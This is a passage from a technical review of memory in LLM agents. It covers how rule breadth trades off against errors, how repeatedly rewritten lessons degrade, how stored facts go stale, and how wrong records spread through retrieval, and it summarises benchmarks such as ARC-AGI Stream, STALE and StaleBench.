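The browser figures come from fewer than 50 harmful incidents in each test, so that difference could be due to chance. Xiao and colleagues also ran their own rules on 85 safe tasks and found no false alarms. But they tested GPT-5's rules only on dangerous tasks, and those tests can't show how often a broad rule interrupts harmless work. They conclude that people need to check and correct rules written by a model.

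### Too narrow or too broad

Adding conditions to a rule makes it less likely to be wrong but also less useful. Zhu and Simmons point out that GPT-4 is given the agent's past observations when it chooses an action, so it may include conditions that merely happened to be true at the time. A rule that covers only eggs in a grey box on a Tuesday would rarely be wrong, but it would apply so seldom that it would save few model calls.

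Whether a narrow or a broad rule is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a robot will handle 100 boxes of eggs. A narrow rule covers 40 of them and is always right. A broad rule covers all 100 and is right for 90. The robot reasons live about any box its rule does not cover. As in the earlier example, using a rule takes one step, while live reasoning takes four steps and is right 90% of the time.

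| Price of an error | Total cost with the narrow rule | Total cost with the broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 40 + 60 × 6 = 400 steps | 100 + 10 × 20 = 300 steps |
| 100 steps | 40 + 60 × 14 = 880 steps | 100 + 10 × 100 = 1,100 steps |

The narrow and broad rules take the same number of steps overall when each error adds 45 steps. The broad rule is right 90% of the time overall, which makes it look as good as live reasoning, but that figure includes the 40 easy boxes that the narrow rule also gets right. The broad rule gets only 50 of the other 60 right, or 83%. An agent deciding whether to drop a condition should therefore look at how the rule performs on the cases this would add.

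It is also easier to notice that a rule is too narrow than that it is too broad. When a narrow chunk fails to match, a Soar agent can reach an impasse, reason through the new case and learn another chunk. A chunk that is too broad matches the new case and prevents the impasse, so the agent applies the chunk without reasoning through the case.

By contrast, a safety rule that blocks actions lets dangerous ones through without warning if it is too narrow. If it is too broad, it stops harmless work, which a user is likely to notice and report. It is therefore reasonable to start with a broad rule and add exceptions, as long as blocking the action is itself safe. A robot that refuses to water a plant does little harm, but a car that brakes hard for every nearby obstacle may be hit from behind.

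## Does rewriting stored lessons improve them or damage them?

An agent that writes a lesson after every task soon has hundreds of them, many nearly identical. Developers often add a consolidation step, in which a language model rewrites many episodes or lessons into fewer, more general ones. This keeps the prompt short and should make the lessons apply more widely. But the model bases each new version partly on its own earlier rewrites. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that repeatedly consolidated lessons often improve at first and then get worse, sometimes until the agent would do as well or better with no memory.

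### One pass or many

The researchers gave a model the same episodes in three ways. In the one-pass condition, it wrote lessons from all the episodes at once. In the grouped condition, it wrote lessons separately for each type of task, and software joined the results. In the streaming condition, it received the episodes in batches and updated its lessons after each batch, as a working agent would have to. An agent then attempted test tasks with all the lessons in its prompt.

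On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, streaming scored 17 to 38 percentage points below a single pass. Grouping the episodes by task type worked better than pooling them, and streams with mixed batches got worse faster than streams with one type per batch. The episodes were the same, so the differences came from how the model processed them.

More experience could also make the lessons worse. On ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, scores peaked near the 20th update and declined through the 100th. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent scored 0.64 with workflows that Agent Workflow Memory had drawn from 8 examples, but 0.20, the same as with no memory, when the workflows came from 128 examples.

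Performance declined even when the starting collection was good. GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful household episodes, and Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 test tasks using them. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, then rewrote the collection 200 times, adding six episodes each time. After that, Qwen3.5-27B completed 22 tasks, compared with 19 with no memory. The rewrites lost a lesson explaining that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. Of the 38 entries in the final collection, 21 began with advice to light the target with a desk lamp, which matters in only 8 of the 48 tasks.

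### Puzzles the model had already solved

Zhang and colleagues also built ARC-AGI Stream, a set of puzzles for which they knew what the model should learn from each episode. In each puzzle, the model sees pairs of coloured grids and has to write a Python function that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Each puzzle combines one of six ways to select objects, such as taking the largest, with one of seven ways to change them, such as recolouring.

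They picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it write lessons from correct solutions to those same puzzles. With lessons from a single pass, it still solved 18. When it updated its lessons after every puzzle and went through the set ten times, it solved only 10, or 53%. (The paper's abstract reports that the model "fails on 54%", but the results in the body show roughly that share solved.)

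The damage is probably smaller than the drop from 100% suggests. The researchers chose these puzzles because GPT-5.4 had solved them, and a model that succeeds once may fail on another try. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on other tasks in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, where an agent rerun without memory failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved. In ten repetitions of the 19-puzzle test, the model averaged 70.0% with one-pass lessons and 55.8% with streamed lessons, a gap of 14 points instead of 42.

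A larger test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. The table shows the results of ten runs.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after going through the puzzles once | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after going through them ten times | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The selection of puzzles guarantees the 33 in the first row, but it cannot explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%. In the middle row, the average had barely changed, yet the agent never solved 11 of the puzzles, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons had made it more reliable on some puzzles and unable to solve others.

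### Wrong groups, lost conditions and narrow streams

The researchers read the stored lessons to find out what had gone wrong, and found that the model had sometimes combined episodes that did not belong together. While writing a lesson about puzzles that keep only the objects inside a frame, GPT-5.4 added steps for finding a matching shape outside the frame and marking the centre of its partner. Those steps came from other types of puzzle, and no puzzle needed the combination. When the model could keep episodes without summarising them, it eventually collected examples of all six types, but this took 71 updates and 568 examples, so an agent that has to write lessons after every eight examples must start long before it has collected all six.

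After GPT-5.4 had gone through a set of 19 puzzles ten times, its memory had shrunk to a single entry. The entry described treating the largest object as a frame, deleting everything outside it and hollowing out whatever was inside. GPT-5.4 was then given a new puzzle in which the rule was to delete every object of one colour. It followed the entry and failed on all ten test grids, although it got all ten right without memory.

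Rewriting can also remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. The first version of one entry about framed objects included a note that some puzzles also mirror the objects inside. A later version replaced the reference to mirroring with one to recolouring, and the final version replaced that with one to shifting. In another test, GPT-5-mini made 50 rewrites of its lesson about recolouring the largest object. The first version referred to "max size", but the last referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute", so a reader could no longer tell what to measure.

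ExpeL's voting system did not catch this kind of drift. In a test on household tasks, its top insight began as specific advice about examining one object with another, such as a lamp. After 200 updates, it had become advice to take actions that "directly advance the current subgoal", which applies to any task. By then it had 99 votes, most of them for earlier wording, because an insight keeps its votes when an edit changes its content.

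When an agent's episodes are similar, the model may mistake their details for requirements. Agents trained repeatedly on one type of puzzle continued to solve exact copies but failed on simple variations. An ACE entry for household tasks advised putting a heated mug straight into the cabinet, although other tasks of that type require a countertop or shelf.

A single bad entry can do considerable harm. One of eight WebShop workflows was to keep going to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, with no definition of "suitable" and no rule for when to stop. After the researchers deleted it, GPT-5.4-mini bought exactly the right product in 14 of 50 attempts, up from 7, and GPT-5-mini in 23, up from 18. Each figure comes from a single run, but both models also turned pages less than half as often as before.

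### Rewriting, rereading and deleting

To find out which part of an update causes the damage, Zhang and colleagues varied the information and actions available to GPT-5.4 when it updated its lessons. It received one puzzle at a time for 400 updates and then attempted new ones. Without memory, it solved 38.6% of the new puzzles.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy on new puzzles |
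|---|---|
| Rewrite old entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the episodes and their solution code, with no lessons | 76.6% |

The researchers call rewriting the most damaging single step, but the table only partly supports this. Forbidding rewriting raised the score by 6.8 points, and hiding the old entries raised it by another 20, so reading earlier mistakes seems to do at least as much harm as overwriting good text. Allowing entries to be deleted also helped.

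Hiding the old entries from the model is impractical because it can't avoid duplicating entries it isn't shown. With eight puzzles per update, the collection grew to almost five times as many entries when the old ones were hidden as when they were visible, and it eventually exceeded the context window.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between 70.0% and 76.6% to information lost when the model first turns an episode into a lesson. But episodes with solutions in English instead of code scored 70.4%, so the episodes' advantage may come mainly from having working code to copy.

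Less frequent updates reduced the damage. When the model had to consolidate 32 puzzles at a time, with rewriting allowed, it scored 59.0% instead of 43.2%. The length of the prompt does not explain the decline, since padding it with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

### Letting the agent manage its own memory

In ARC-AGI Stream, the model can retain a raw episode, delete an entry, or consolidate several episodes into a lesson. The researchers compared agents that had to consolidate at every update, agents that could choose whether to, and agents that could only retain and delete. Agents with a choice filled their space for episodes and wrote few lessons. When the researchers withheld the episodes and left only the lessons, accuracy fell to the level achieved without memory. Agents that could not write lessons did as well as those with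 a choice.

According to the abstract, agents that could choose when to consolidate were twice as accurate as those forced to do it. Across ten repeated runs, the difference was much smaller and less consistent. After 400 updates, agents with a choice scored higher with one puzzle per update (49.0% against 43.2%), but lower with eight (39.8% against 47.8%) and with 32 (55.4% against 59.0%). Access to the episodes seems to matter more than the freedom to decide when to consolidate.

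In a further test, OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, could inspect, revise and delete anything in its memory. Each model had its maximum reasoning budget.

| Model | No memory | Best score | Updates before the best score | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 128 | 18% |

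The test had only 50 puzzles, and GPT-5.5's best score was just one puzzle better than its score without memory. By definition, later scores also can't be higher than the best one. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the declines of GLM and DeepSeek, which each lost 11 puzzles from their peak. Claude Sonnet 5 declined too, but its memory still helped after 400 updates.

### When consolidated lessons help

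Consolidated lessons often beat having no memory, even when they do worse than episodes. GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of the household tasks without memory, 85% with an ACE playbook written with access to correct answers, and 92% with the best collection of episodes.

On AppWorld, ACE sometimes scored higher than collections of episodes. When given correct answers, ACE raised Qwen3.5-27B from 66% to 76%, while the best collection of episodes reached 73%. Without correct answers, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5 from 68% to 74%, compared with 70% for episodes. But GPT-5-mini scored 10% with ACE and correct answers, 14% with no memory and 23% with episodes.

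These comparisons slightly favour episodes, because the researchers tried six ways of selecting them and counted a lesson-based method as beaten if any of the six did better. For AppWorld, a model had first summarised each episode in prose to save space. The results therefore support keeping episodes separate, but not necessarily keeping every word.

Zhang and colleagues, the separate group that developed ACE, got a better result with DeepSeek-V3.1. The model scored 59.4% on AppWorld with a playbook built from training tasks with correct answers, and 46.0% with as many worked examples as would fit in the prompt. They also warned about rewriting stored lessons. In their test of another system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, one update cut the memory from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored without memory.

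Keeping separate entries did not fully protect ACE from decline. In later tests by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, ACE's score on AppWorld fell 50 points from its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points with Claude Sonnet 5. All seven published systems they tested declined in at least one setting.

The developers of these systems do not appear to have replied directly, but one of them, Mem0, had already stopped overwriting memories in April 2026. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that updates sometimes erased key details and deletions removed facts that would have been useful later. The new version only adds facts, so when a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both cities stay on record. Mem0's score on LongMemEval, a test of conversational memory, rose from 67.8 to 94.4, but Mem0 improved its search at the same time, so the gain can't be credited to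 ending overwriting alone.

Revision can also correct a mistaken lesson. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent that ran out of moves while looking for an apple and a potato. After the agent found such objects in later episodes, its memory was revised to attribute the early failures to the number of moves that searching took.

### Keeping lessons and their episodes

Storing a raw episode takes no extra model calls, while summarizing takes one call per episode and extracting facts takes one per step, according to *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026). But the stored episodes eventually add up to more than the agent can read at once. If an agent completes 50 tasks a day and each episode takes up 2,000 tokens, ten days of work will fill a context window of a million tokens. *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls the typical failure of such stores "undisciplined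 accumulation".

An agent can search for a few relevant records instead of loading them all, but the search gets harder as similar records pile up. Mem0's new system scored 64.1 on a test with a million tokens of history and 48.6 with ten million. Separate records may also leave a general fact unstated. In Mem0's example, a user orders pad thai every Friday for two months. Eight records of those orders don't help with choosing a restaurant unless the system works out that the user likes Thai food.

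Agents seem to make better use of episodes than of lessons. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the memories of four systems to see whether their behaviour would change. Performance usually dropped sharply when they replaced episodes with irrelevant ones, but often barely changed when they corrupted the lessons or replaced them with meaningless symbols. In one system that stored only lessons, removing them reduced success, but replacing them with symbols made little difference.

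This seems to conflict with GPT-5.4 copying a bad puzzle lesson into its code. One likely reason for the difference is that the puzzle lessons were detailed procedures, while Zhao and colleagues found that many of the lessons they studied were too vague to guide an action.

Lee and colleagues combined both forms in a system called WikiTrace. A model writes up to three lessons from each episode and never edits them. Each lesson links to a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full episode. The agent starts with all the lessons and opens the linked records when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed attempt.

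Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with both lessons and links. ExpeL, which keeps revising one list, averaged 80.3 with the same model and training episodes. Adding the links also reduced the agent's failure rate on tasks it usually solved without memory, from 6.5% to 4.5%.

The researchers also had a model examine 355 failures across five memory systems. All were on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. The model traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In one case, under an ExpeL rule, a lamp task counted as finished once the object was beside the lit lamp, although the episode behind the rule showed otherwise. An agent with access to that episode could have found the mistake.

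In the three simulated worlds where the researchers counted, WikiTrace agents opened the linked records in 22% of attempts at easy tasks and 44% of attempts at hard ones. The researchers built each memory once and did not add to it during the tests. An agent that kept adding lessons without editing or deleting any would eventually have too many to read at the start of a task.

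## What happens when a correct rule goes out of date?

The egg robot's fridge rule was correct in March. By June it was wrong because the family had gotten hens and moved the eggs to the counter, but nothing in the rule showed that it was out of date.

### Why a rule has no expiry date

When an agent forms a rule, it often leaves out the facts that made the rule right. Suppose the robot runs on Soar, and its long-term memory records that this family buys its eggs from a supermarket, which sells them chilled. The robot recalls this fact in a substate, concludes that the eggs should stay cold, and learns a chunk for putting eggs in the fridge. As with the guest's nut allergy, the recalled fact does not become a condition of the chunk.

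In June, someone tells the robot about the hens, and it corrects the fact in its memory. The chunk does not use that memory, so the robot still puts the eggs in the fridge. The Soar manual warns that an agent can modify its long-term knowledge after learning a chunk, and that different knowledge can lead to different reasoning. The chunk has not changed since March, when it met the manual's test of correctness, but it no longer meets that test.

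The chunk also keeps the robot from discovering the problem. If the robot reasoned afresh, it would use the corrected fact and reach the right answer, but the chunk prevents the impasse that would trigger that reasoning. Facts stored by the kitchen agent have a similar effect. Zhu and Simmons see an advantage in the agent carrying facts to a new kitchen, since most American households keep eggs in the fridge. But the agent would not ask again in a household outside America, where eggs may be kept out of the fridge.

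Storing a method instead of its result avoids part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues tested this with questions that required following two to four links in a knowledge base, and they edited the facts as the questions came in. One agent stored the final answers. Another stored the path of links and followed it again each time. Neither ever retired a stored item, and with Qwen3-8B each averaged 1.45 model calls per question. The agent that stored answers gave stale answers to 12.9% of questions, compared with about 1% for the agent that stored paths. The robot's equivalent would be a rule to look up where this family keeps its eggs, instead of a rule that names the fridge.

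In that test, storing answers still helped even though some had gone stale. The agent with stored answers was right 53.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% for live reasoning, because Qwen3-8B often made mistakes when it followed the links itself.

A conclusion is also harder to correct when nobody can tell where it came from. *Always-On Agents* cites a 2026 study by Kwon in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but not its source did worse than an empty memory.

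A rule may depend on a fact about the user, a fact about the wider world, a tool, or the language model itself. Most of the large tests researchers have run concern facts about users.

### Changes in the user's life

People rarely announce that something they said months ago is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a user mentions a change only indirectly. In half of them, the conflict is direct, as when a user who lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, it is propagated, meaning that a change in one part of the user's life undermines a fact about another. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg.

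The researchers placed both statements in a history of up to 150,000 tokens and then asked three kinds of question. The first was a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second treated the old fact as still true, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third was an open request, such as one for a weekly commuting plan, that mentioned neither the bike nor the leg. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8% of the time.

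| System | Type of conflict | Recognises the change | Rejects the false assumption | Acts on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Propagated | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | Propagated | 9% | 2% | 17% |
| CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini | Direct | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini | Propagated | 89% | 75% | 43% |

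Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 55.2%, the highest of any model without added memory software. It usually recognised that a fact was outdated when asked about it, but it often went along with requests that assumed the fact was still true.

LightMem, the best existing memory system in the test, retrieved the new statement for 67.8% of the open requests, but it still failed 78.6% of the requests for which it did so. The problem began when LightMem stored the statement. The old fact was among the three most similar entries 60.5% of the time, but LightMem judged that only 3.3% of those old entries needed updating, so both versions stayed in memory.

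Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one propagated conflict, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later reports finding a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat. The benchmark treats this as proof that the user has moved, but a careful assistant might reasonably ask whether they have.

CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, settles such conflicts when new information arrives. It looks for old entries that the information could affect, including entries about other parts of the user's life. A model then decides whether to keep each one, mark it as stale, replace it or mark the matter as unknown. CUPMEM answers the user's questions only from entries that are still in force. This raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 8.7% to 68.0%, and most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting false assumptions. On open requests, GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM still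 did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro without it.

### Updated memory, unchanged answers

An assistant can have the right fact in its memory and still plan around the old one. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, trace part of this problem to how software checks answers. A checker usually looks for false statements in a draft, but a list of weekend ideas can assume that the user still lives in Seattle without stating it. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it found the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions and in all answers to questions that contained the assumption themselves, but in only 38% of answers to open requests.

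The StateAuditor system first lists what has changed in the user's life, then checks whether the draft answer fits each change. A model proposes the changes and quotes the evidence for them. Ordinary software checks that the quotations are real and that the new statement came after the old one, but it cannot confirm that the new statement overrides the old one. A model then rewrites the answer.

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5% across all 400 STALE scenarios when it answered from retrieved excerpts. StateAuditor raised the score to 73.6%, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version. A control that used the same evidence and number of model calls but skipped the step that proposes changes scored 69.2%, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement. Another variant scored 87.9%, but it read all three questions about a scenario together, which a working assistant could not do.

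The full system also changed 80% of the answers in cases with no conflict, mostly by adding a request for the user to confirm something. A version that only repaired outdated assumptions changed 3% of these answers and scored 72.3% on STALE. StateAuditor did not improve results on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

Scores on STALE have risen well above 55.2%, but mainly because of software around the model. Claude Sonnet 5's 39.5% cannot be fairly compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, because Gemini 3.1 Pro read the whole history. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on an adapted version of the propagated scenarios, in which an agent leaves a team and returns after others have changed the plans. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% there with an ordinary static memory and 88.8% with TRACE, a method that decides what a returning agent may still rely on. The adapted test is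 probably easier than the original, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger and later model than Gemini 3 Flash, averaged only 46% on the original propagated scenarios. The higher scores therefore do not show that newer models have solved the original test. TRACE also did not consistently improve scores on a test where updates were explicit.

### Rewriting notes as facts change

STALE gives plain models the entire history, whereas a long-running agent often has only its own notes. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) measured how much worse an agent does when it relies on notes, using 78 questions about facts that changed between conversations. The agent read one conversation at a time, rewrote its notes after each one and answered from the notes alone. The notes were limited to 300 characters, or about 50 words.

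GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly with the full conversations in its prompt and 77% from its notes. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 82% and 63%. In a smaller test with 25 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about 2 conversations to 48. Accuracy stayed at 28% with 24 times as much space for notes.

Many of these errors were missing answers rather than outdated ones. When asked where Rachel had moved, for example, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about Rachel. The extra conversations in the longer histories were also unrelated to the fact being tested, so the test measures forgetting as well as failure to update.

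Patel then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to keep better notes. The training used artificial conversations in which a fact changes, and rewarded the model for giving the current value at the end. On the 78 real questions, its score rose from 7 correct (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). This suggests training can help, but the evidence is a single run and a difference of six questions. The run also left out the penalty Patel had designed for outdated answers, so the model may only have learned to lose fewer facts. Patel also cites OpenAI's results for updating outdated context in ChatGPT's memory, where success rose from 9.4% in 2024 to 75.1%.

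### Changes in the world

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used dated records to test memory systems on 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. Each system received statements of the facts in order, then a question about the current situation. Ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the 468 facts in the final test. Old and new versions both name the athlete, so similarity to the question does not favor the newer one.

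Sorting the closest matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but it did not reliably improve the final answers. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly when it read the top five results.

| How the memory handled versions | Current version first | Correct answers without dates | Correct answers with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept all, ranked by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
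| Kept all, put the newest of the top matches first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Kept all, matched the name and ranked by date | 98.9% | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| Matched the name and overwrote old versions | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% |

For each question, the last two memories returned the same first result and differed only in whether the other four included old versions. Without dates, the old versions lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 65.6 percentage points and that of another model, GLM-4.6, by 29.5. The order of the results also affected Qwen2.5-14B, which did worse with the newest version first than with plain similarity search, but better than plain similarity search when Murshed reversed that list.

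Showing the year of each statement removed most of the problem, provided the years were right. Overwriting also worked, but only when the memory correctly matched statements about the same fact. One memory overwrote entries by matching the exact name. It put the current version first 97.2% of the time, but this fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" instead of "Marcelo Ebrard".

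Murshed tested working memory systems on 150 of the facts and found further faults. Graphiti marked most outdated facts as invalid, but its standard search ignored the marks. Answers based on that search were correct 59.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the search used the marks. Answers from a recent version of Mem0, which no longer updates old entries, were correct 62.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for an older version that did. Keeping old entries may protect details, but these results show that it can make answers less accurate when the software does not also show the model which version is current.

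Changes in the world often affect only some of the cases that a stored item covers. Zhou and colleagues found that, on a timeline of public facts from 1992 to 2016, a typical set of related answers changed by about 3.3% a year. An item covering such a set stays useful but gradually becomes too general. Similarly, the fridge rule may still be right for shop-bought eggs after the family gets hens.

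### Changes in the language model

A provider can replace the model behind an agent without changing anything the agent has stored, but the stored rules may become more or less useful. If the new model is more accurate, a rule must be more reliable to be worth using, as the break-even condition showed. The new model may also maintain or interpret the agent's notes differently.

In Murshed's test of LangMem, another memory system, for example, answers were correct 83.3% of the time when Qwen2.5-14B maintained the memory, but only 61.3% of the time when GLM-4.6 did. Qwen2.5-14B read the results in both cases. Accuracy was lower with GLM-4.6 because it tended to merge old and new values into a single chronology.

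*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) compares how four sizes of the Qwen3 model react to the same stale notes. Its 300 short scenarios each offer three possible actions. In half of them, the model needs a stored fact, such as the user's usual airline, and has no other source for it. In these scenarios, all four models followed the stale fact at least 92% of the time, which is unsurprising because nothing in the prompt gave them a reason to doubt it.

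The other half offers a real choice between a calendar that lists Room B for a meeting and an old note that lists Room A. The researchers made the note look more trustworthy in stages, for example by dating it later than the calendar entry.

| Model size (parameters) | Followed a plain stale note | Followed the most misleading stale note |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
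| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

The larger models ignored the plain note but were the most likely to follow the misleading one. A date just one day later sharply increased errors, and a bigger difference added little. The larger models read dates more accurately, which may have made them easier to mislead with a false one. Preferring the newer of two records is usually sensible, so the errors were partly due to the false dates in the records. An agent could create such false dates itself if it rewrote an old lesson and gave it the date of the rewrite.

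Adding the source and date of each item raised accuracy to 90% and 95% for the two larger models, but only to 79% and 72% for the two smaller ones. Removing the stale note raised accuracy to at least 95% for all four. Later dates had a similar effect on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but hardly any at 1 billion. These are all small models, and the strongest current ones may not make the same mistake, but the results show that a note that is harmless with one model can mislead its replacement.

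### Changes in tools, and how far the results apply to rules for action

STALE, Supersede and the study by Sun and He all concern personal facts, while StaleBench concerns public ones. *The Memory Trust Gap* scores a choice of action, but the outdated information is still a fact. The egg rule, web workflows and stored programs prescribe actions, and researchers have tested outdated instructions of this kind less thoroughly.

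The clearest risk to correct rules is a change in the software they depend on. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) warns that a stored skill for calling an online service can fail silently when the service changes its addresses or the type of input it accepts. *SoK* (2026), another survey, notes that an attacker can exploit this by changing a skill's surroundings without touching the skill. It found that few systems check for such changes in advance. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites experiments by El Hattami and colleagues in which agents with stored web workflows lost 11 to 14 percentage points when the interface changed but the tasks stayed the same.

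Newer tests isolate the problem more directly. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) tests whether a procedure learned on a website still works after the site changes. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) keeps the text of a procedure fixed and changes what the task requires, then looks for signs that the agent still follows the old procedure. In *TEPA* (2026), an agent had to infer from its results that its memories no longer applied. After a complete reversal, an agent that could not revoke old memories did worse than one with no memory.

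A rule's past success offers little reassurance that it is still correct. In their coding experiment, Zhou and colleagues revised the requirements of some of the 521 tasks and changed some of Python's functions after agents had stored working programs. Most of the programs that went out of date had never failed before, so counting past successes would have made them look like the safest in the store. This makes it harder to detect outdated programs from failures.

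The findings about facts probably apply best to text lessons, because a model reads a lesson much as it reads a fact. An agent with both "eggs go in the fridge" and "eggs go on the counter" in its prompt faces the same contradiction as the models in StaleBench. A lesson can also depend on something it does not mention, as the cycling plan depends on a healthy leg.

The low scores on STALE may understate the problem for rules and programs that run without a model, such as a Soar chunk or a recorded series of taps. A model that reads a stale lesson may notice that it conflicts with the current situation, but no model reads these before they run.

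An outdated action sometimes fails visibly. If a website removes a button, a stored program that needs it will stop, and the agent can ask a model for help, as SkillDroid does. But an outdated fact about a user's commute produces a plausible plan and no error message. A change to a tool is most dangerous when the old steps still work but have a different effect. If a shop's "Buy" button used to open a basket and now places the order at once, the program will still press it and report success.

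## How do wrong rules spread within an agent and between agents?

A stored program that places an order by mistake may still report success, and the agent may save that report as an example to follow. One wrong entry can then lead to others, first in the agent's own memory and later in other agents that share its memory or inherit its notes.

### Following the closest record

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that store whole episodes and retrieve the records of the most similar tasks as examples for each new one. (They are a different group from the developers of TRACE.)

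The experiments covered three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. The experiments measured two similarities for every task. Input similarity compares the new task with the task in the retrieved record, and output similarity compares the agent's output with the output in that record. A plagiarism detector measured output similarity for the code. The car's paths were compared using a score that is 1 for identical paths and approaches 0 as the paths move apart.

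As the agents' memories grew, the tasks they retrieved became more similar to the new tasks, and their outputs became more similar to the stored outputs. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property. The driving agent behaved the same way with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

This correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. The researchers got stronger evidence by retrieving the same examples for the driving agent but replacing its own earlier paths with the correct ones. It immediately did better. When the agent stored everything, or used only a lenient check, it fell further behind this error-free version over time. In a separate run, they added random errors to the agent's starting records, and its performance fell quickly within 500 tasks, even though it stored nothing new.

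### One mistake, several records

Suppose the egg robot stores every episode and retrieves the three closest ones. On Monday it puts hens' eggs in the fridge, although this family keeps eggs on the counter. On Wednesday it unpacks duck eggs, retrieves Monday's record, puts them in the fridge too and stores a second record. On Friday it does the same with quail eggs. Someone then moves the quail eggs to the counter, and the robot stores that as a fourth record. The next time it unpacks eggs, at least two of the three records it retrieves will show eggs going in the fridge. All three fridge records come from Monday's mistake, although they look like separate experiences, and deleting Monday's record would leave the other two.

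A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose an agent retrieves one record per task, chosen without regard to whether it is right. It makes a mistake 10% of the time after reading a correct record and 80% of the time after reading a wrong one. If a share w of its records is wrong, its chance of a mistake is:

0.1(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.1 + 0.7w

If the agent stores every result, w gradually approaches one third, the solution of w = 0.1 + 0.7w. The agent's error rate rises from 10% to 33%, even though the tasks and the model have not changed. If a check discards every wrong result, the rate stays at 10%. If the check misses half of the wrong results but keeps all the right ones, the rate settles at about 16%, so even a mediocre check prevents most of the extra errors. This assumes that the check misses errors at random. If it always misses the same kind of error, that kind can still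 build up.

### Storing less and deleting by results

Xiong and colleagues compared several ways of managing the memory. In the lenient check, a language model judged the agent's work. The strict check compared the work with the correct answer, to simulate a reviewer who is always right. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

| What the agent kept | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
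|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Records that passed the lenient check | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| The same, with deletion by history | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Records that passed the strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, with deletion by history | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. The lenient check nearly doubled the health-records agent's success rate, but the driving agent did worse with it than with just its starting records. The results with the strict check are an upper limit, since a working agent rarely has access to the right answer.

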